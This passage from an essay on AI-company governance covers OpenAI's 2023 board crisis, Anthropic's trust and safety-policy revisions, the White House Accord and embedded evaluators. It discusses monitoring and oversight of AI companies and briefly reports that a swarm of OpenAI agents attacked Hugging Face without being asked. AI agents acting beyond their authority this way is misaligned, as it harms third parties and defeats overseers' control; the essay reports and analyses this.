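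The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other facility. In a 13 November report, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency had also noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is believed to store much of its highly enriched uranium, and asked for urgent access.

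Iran's treaty obligation to admit inspectors did not depend on the 2015 deal and remains in force. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, quotes the government as calling routine inspection under attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable". The argument is self-serving, since secrecy also helps a government that wants a bomb. But inspection would carry a real military risk, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, because a full account of the surviving uranium would show the United States and Israel where to strike next.

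In November, Iran, Russia and China told the agency's board that full inspections could resume only after the hostilities and threats ended and Iran received "convincing guarantees" against further attacks, as Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports. The agency cannot provide those guarantees. They would have to come from the United States and Israel, and Iran would have to believe them.

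## OpenAI's board: a formal power to dismiss the chief executive

Unlike Iran and the United States, which had no authority above them to hold them to the 2015 deal, a chief executive answers to a board of directors that can dismiss him. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a board with unusual independence from investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the board's power over him as a reason nobody needed to trust him personally. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later.

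### The structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit would keep control and receive any profit above a cap on what investors and employees could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

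According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the board ran the nonprofit, which owned a management company that controlled the business. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a minority economic interest and no seat on the board. Its licence did not cover AGI, and the board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

OpenAI's charter says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Fortune, 2023). A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, but humanity cannot vote or sue. The directors chose their own successors, and no shareholder could remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was registered, and California, where it was based, could enforce its charitable purpose in court.

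In June 2023 an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco asked Altman whether the world should trust him. "No one person should be trusted here," he replied, according to the transcript published by Fast Company Middle East. He added that he had no shares with extra votes and that the board could fire him. Robison (2023) reports from the same event that Altman owned no equity in OpenAI and said he already had "enough money". Altman, whom the board was supposed to restrain, was arguing for trust in the institution rather than in any one person.

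### The dismissal and return, 17–22 November 2023

The board then had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over from Altman until the board found a permanent successor.

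The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. The board said this had hindered its work, but gave no example.

Brockman resigned that afternoon. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three others who had left by the evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Brockman said he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had learned of the board's decision a minute before the public did.

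Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Quartz reports that Altman later told Bloomberg the board had almost immediately asked him to come back, and that choosing Shear instead was "real deception".

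On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate both men and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everybody. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and agreed to an investigation. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

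### The review and the directors' accounts

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the full report. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond, and had not foreseen how much the decision would destabilise the company. According to the lawyers, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

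Toner gave a more specific account in a podcast interview that May. She said that the board had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's launch in 2022, that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Altman disagreed with her recollection. Taylor replied that the review had concluded that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal.

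That conclusion doesn't refute Toner. Directors may dismiss an executive because they can no longer believe him, even if they don't object to any particular product, and a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot believe what executives say about it. But the published summary does not show which of her allegations the lawyers investigated or whether they found them true. The review also shared a weakness with the pollution audits in Gujarat, because OpenAI chose and paid the lawyers and decided how much to publish. However, the new board had some reason to want to hear any unfavourable finding before it committed itself to Altman, and the lawyers accepted that the old directors had been entitled to act.

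### Why a valid power failed

Nobody needed to show that the dismissal was unlawful in order to reverse it. The people on whom the company depended only had to threaten to leave. Suppose that keeping a bad chief executive would destroy a share h of what the company could contribute to its mission, and that dismissing him would destroy a share f because people and money would go with him. Dismissal then serves the mission only when

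h > f

On the Friday, a director who expected keeping Altman to destroy 30% of the company's contribution, and dismissing him to destroy 10%, could reasonably vote to dismiss. By Monday, nine in ten employees had signed the letter threatening to leave. If the loss was proportional to the number of people leaving, dismissal would destroy about 90% of the contribution, and it made sense only if keeping Altman would destroy more than that. If only half of the signatories meant it, dismissal would still destroy about 45%.

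Microsoft's offer made the threat worse for the board. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. For a nonprofit that feared its own technology, that position was coherent only if destroying the company stopped the work. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the work at a company with ordinary duties to its shareholders.

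Many of the staff held OpenAI shares, so they were not neutral judges. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that the dismissal seemed likely to sink a valuation of more than $80 billion, and attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees. The rule that kept directors with financial stakes out of sensitive votes did not restrain employees with financial stakes, who had more influence by leaving together than a vote would have given them.

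But how many people left depended partly on what they thought of the decision, and the board gave them almost no information to judge it by. Employees who had worked with Altman for years had to choose between their own experience of him and the board's one sentence about his candour. Toner later said that the directors had worked in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. They may have been right, but the secrecy also kept them from preparing Microsoft, the senior staff or a lasting successor.

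The directors also had no independent source of information. Most of what a board knows about a company comes from the chief executive and the people who report to him. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. She reported to Altman, became his interim replacement, and within days was asking for his return. An outside examiner with regular access could have given the board evidence it was free to cite. The evaluators that Altman promised in 2026 to admit might partly fill that role.

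The employees' revolt can also be seen as a check that worked. Four people had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive without a proper inquiry, and they answered to nobody who could vote them out. Almost all the employees thought the decision was wrong, and they knew the company better than the outside directors did. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive may be safer if it fails when the directors cannot persuade anyone else. The review's criticisms of the process support this view.

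The two explanations are hard to separate because the board never tried a well-documented dismissal. Good evidence would probably have reduced the number of signatures, but it would not have removed the employees' financial interest or Microsoft's ability to hire them, so a future board with a better case could still lose. Fortune (2024) reports that when Altman was reminded at Davos of his remark that the board could fire him, he answered, "The board did that." The board did legally dismiss him, but a power to dismiss is only useful as a safeguard if the dismissal lasts.

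### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed changing its corporate structure. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* argues that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares and "less structural bespokeness". The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would own shares in it but give up control.

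Critics, including former employees, appealed to the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the founders had deliberately given the nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors, unlike those under the old structure, would have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests.

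On 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the PBC must advance its mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in it. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, and the cap on investors' returns ended.

The attorneys general agreed conditionally not to oppose the restructuring. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, which answers part of the critics' objection. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

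These conditions are more precise than a duty to humanity, and public officials can enforce them. But at the time of the change, everyone on the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the professor who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so using the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors would largely have meant seven people removing themselves. The conditions can also be renegotiated. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure hinder a stock market listing. Alnoor Ebrahim, in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, thinks OpenAI's recent changes already signal that it prioritizes profits over safety, though he acknowledges that it still mentions safety when discussing its mission.

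Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, challenged the conversion in a federal lawsuit, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given money for. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the conversion before a trial, so the attorneys general set its terms. Sutskever testified about his memo in this lawsuit.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

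Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter. They set up Anthropic's governance differently. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this legal form only lets directors consider the public and doesn't make them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore created a trust of five people who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the Trust's power comes from a special class of shares, which lets it elect some of the directors.

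The Trust got this power in stages. It elected one of Anthropic's five directors in late 2023, when investors and clients were asking the company's general counsel whether the OpenAI crisis could happen at Anthropic too. He said it could not. In a statement to TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Anthropic pointed out that the Trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see such a crisis happening there. In April 2026 Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether this fulfilled the company's earlier promise.

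The Trust was weaker than its majority suggested, because a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers described this as a safeguard against trustees who misused their position. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that investors could use it to remove an inconvenient trustee as easily as a bad one. Outsiders could not judge how likely that was without knowing how large the majority had to be and who held the votes.

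When Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, the Trust kept its board seats, but the founders gained a new power. The Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts that majority at four of seven directors. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder still with the company has one vote on how to use that share, so four of the seven founders can outvote all public shareholders combined.

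Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares for voting on certain matters. If he is right, the founders have gained a large part of the override that once worried the Trust's critics. This protects the mission better from impatient investors than from founders who misjudge it.

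| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The existing directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust chooses four of seven. The founders have most of the votes for the rest |
| Whose interests the directors serve | The mission first | The mission and other stakeholders, but only the mission on safety and security | Stockholders, people the company affects, and its public purpose |
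| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who can overrule the overseers | The attorneys general, through the courts | The attorneys general, under the 2025 conditions | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The prospectus gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. The Trust would have to persuade its four directors to dismiss him, or replace them with people who would. This extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely and gives the board time to gather evidence, but it also gives the founders time to organise against the Trust. The founders also influence the board's routine work. Because a single holder controls most of the seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual rule that independent directors must choose board nominees.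 Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that chooses nominees, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The purpose the directors must protect is also hard to measure. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts say the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

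The Trust has not yet had a public dispute with Anthropic's management. If its directors dismissed Amodei, they would still need most of the staff to stay, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. The listing may have made that harder, because employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day, and those who sold can more easily afford to leave.

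## AI companies' safety commitments: rules the companies can rewrite

A board that wants to restrain a company's managers needs a standard to hold them to. For catastrophic risks, the standard is usually the company's safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the governance institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

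### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In its original version, the rules for the next level of danger, AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, had four parts:

1. A capability threshold. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.
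2. A test for the threshold. For self-copying, the test was a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks.
3. A required safeguard. Before training such a model, Anthropic needed security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before releasing it, the company needed outside-calibre experts to try hard to extract dangerous help and fail.
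4. A promised action. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training or delay the release.

Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It also aimed for the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger starts. Suppose that a test triggers at an effective compute of 1 and the danger starts at 6. A model that just misses the trigger will have grown only to about 4 by the next test, so the company can still stop in time. This calculation assumes that researchers know where the danger starts, but they could only guess for models that nobody had built.

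In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement and allowed up to six months, rather than three, between tests of improvements made after training. It explained that the shorter schedule had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, but the new rule was much harder to break than the old one, which an inspector could have checked against a calendar and a compute log.

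### From the 2023 pledge to version 3.0

The pledge to pause was central to the original policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called it "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A footnote said that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

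The second version widened the exception. Williams and Freund report that from October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which made the pledge sound firmer than it was.

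Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the original.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards lag behind capabilities | Pause training or delay release | Report the risk and explain any decision to go ahead |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A possible reason to go ahead |
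| When Anthropic still promises to delay | Whenever safeguards lag | If it has a significant lead, or if all its leading rivals are demonstrably safer |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It moved protections stronger than those, including security against theft by most states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the pledge, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it would grade itself on but did not treat as binding.

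Outside checks have a narrow role in version 3.0. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only when the report both covers an extremely capable model and leaves important information out of its public version. Another outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The board and the Trust must also approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks rivals are already creating.

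### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

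These reasons stem from a collective action problem. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of 10. If one pauses and its customers move to the other four, so that each of those adds 2.5 points, the total is still 10. Any of the five could therefore argue that pausing alone achieves nothing, although a pause by all five would remove the whole risk. Anthropic thinks a lone pause could make things worse, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

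This argument holds only if a pause would not change anyone else's behaviour. Williams and Freund think a pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. They add that, by its own reasoning, the company should push harder for regulation. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they conclude that it was better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour.

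In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but says the company still broke promises people had relied on and made later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. In his follow-up post, he reads the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He writes that "the central principle is trust", since Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

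Anthropic grades its own progress on the Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. That is probably real progress, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result.

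### The threshold of November 2026

Williams and Freund describe another argument for dropping the pledge. When crossing a threshold means a costly pause, a company that judges its own models has a reason to decide they have not crossed it. Events in November 2026 partly tested this argument.

Version 3.0 included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it could make two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. The changelog in Anthropic's July version lists four more revisions to the policy between April and July. By August, Anthropic had changed this threshold too, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

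On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The figure could not show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, because the interval includes values above and below 2 and METR used a different comparison period from the one in version 3.0.

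Anthropic had to tell investors about the matter anyway because it was about to list its shares. In its 2 November filing, it said it might soon reach the threshold but that no current model had done so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Eight days later, it updated the filing to tell readers to treat the threshold as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo. The measures that follow include wider monitoring of what AI systems do inside the company, stronger security and more intensive testing, but not an automatic pause.

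This is some evidence for the argument about incentives. Anthropic acknowledged an ambiguous threshold nine days before the biggest commercial event in its history, when doing so did not require a pause. The filing may also have mattered, since investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, and nobody has a comparable right over a voluntary policy. But the company could be candid partly because the acknowledgement had so few consequences. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, condemned it for continuing to race towards self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

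Mowshowitz had already concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow the pace of development on its own. The company does plan to publish a policy framework on that pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

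OpenAI starts from strict requirements and may relax them, while Anthropic, since version 3.0 of its policy, has started from weaker ones and promised to strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same. Loosening the rules is harder under OpenAI's version, because the company has to announce the change and defend it. But both companies judge for themselves what their rivals are doing, usually without access to the rivals' models.

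The effects of a clause like this can also spread from one company to another. If one company releases a dangerous model carelessly, a second can relax its safeguards while staying somewhat more protective than the first. A third can then cite the second to justify relaxing its own. All of them may end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with, even as each follows its policy as written.

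### Scores for the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies also jointly agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights, and nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

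A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The score is therefore a poor measure of how safe the weights were, but a better one of how much an outsider could verify, which for most companies was nothing.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that followed against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

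The criteria are demanding, and different ones would have produced different totals. But most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, and that gap matters whatever the total, because specifying them was close to the center of what the companies had promised in Seoul. Both studies examined documents rather than conduct inside the companies, and both came before Anthropic's rewrite.

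### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of control, under which each company will:

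1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended"
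4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But the signatories accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

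The weakest words are "as intended", because each company decides what its controls are for. An auditor could truthfully report that weak controls work as the company intended. Michael Power criticised this kind of audit of control systems. An auditor with a common standard could do better, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards.

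The Accord's four layers include none of the measures that made Gujarat's pollution audits more honest, such as assigning auditors at random. It also lets the company's own board decide how to respond to a bad audit, and does not require anyone to tell the public.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair.

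The government has built little on the Accord so far. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Individual companies have taken the clearest steps towards outside checking, through contracts with evaluators.

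### Open revision and breach

A company breaches a commitment when it acts against the rule in force at the time, and revises one when it changes the rule before acting. The difference can matter little to somebody who relied on the original promise.

A revision that few people notice gives them hardly more warning than a breach would, as Anthropic's handling of ASL-4 shows. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the warning signs that would reveal it, before training an ASL-3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having set out the tests for those warning signs. When Obsolete asked about this for *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The changelog in version 3.0 lists the decision to drop the promise under March 2025. On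 either date, Anthropic changed the rule before the release, so it revised the promise rather than breaching it. But Obsolete found that the main version history did not explicitly flag the change, which appeared in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

That same month, about when the ASL-3 rules first applied to a model, Anthropic also narrowed them so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the weights. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees capable of theft. The argument may be correct, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule because experience showed how to improve it or because it became too burdensome to follow.

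Revisable rules have advantages. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test a model for dangerous biological skills, and a law that fixed that year's tests would now require useless ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*) that the company had said from the beginning it would have to revise the policy rapidly. The policy also led Anthropic to develop better software for blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons, in order to meet its own ASL-3 standard. Some rivals then adopted similar tools.

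Publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks used to be voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union now require it of leading developers. California's law, SB 53, also requires a large developer to follow its published framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a regulator that can enforce that document cannot automatically enforce the promises in the RSP.

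A promise that a company can revise gives little assurance if revising it costs less than keeping it. If a pause would cost a company $5 billion in sales, and dropping the promise to pause would cost $1 billion in lost goodwill, a company that cares only about money will drop the promise. A pause also costs more as the company grows, so the promise weakens at about the time the company's models become more dangerous. A company with sincere managers may keep the promise anyway, but then outsiders are trusting the managers.

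A notice period would help. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the INF Treaty, but Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. The need for speed is a good reason to let a company change its tests overnight, but a much weaker reason to let it drop a promise to stop. Dropping that promise could require several months' notice and the consent of somebody outside the company, and the company could still keep its tests up to date.

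## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that writes its own safety rules usually also reports on how well it follows them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this problem in September 2026, saying that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His answer was to let outsiders work inside the company and look at the records themselves. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had signed up outside evaluators, on quite different terms.

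### Amodei's proposal and Altman's pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He came to this view because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked the software company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to.

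He proposed three steps. First, each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training processes were aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

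Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company that slows down while its rivals don't loses money and influence, so it needs to know whether they have slowed down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". If a company says it tested a model for dangerous abilities before using it internally, readers of its published report have only its word for this, but an evaluator with a staff account can look up when the test ran, whether anyone repeated it until the model passed, and what the engineers thought of the result.

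Amodei's precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison makes his proposal look slightly stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for a government agency, which chooses the supervisor and can order the bank to change what it does. Anthropic chose its own evaluators, and they can't order it to do anything.

Sam Altman responded the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Critics have since judged OpenAI's arrangement by whether it provides employee-like access.

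### What outsiders could see before

AI companies had worked with outside testers for years. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. These testers examine the models the company gives them, but see little of how it trained them or uses them internally.

The non-profit METR had already gone further in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and a good deal of unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the unpublished facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits.

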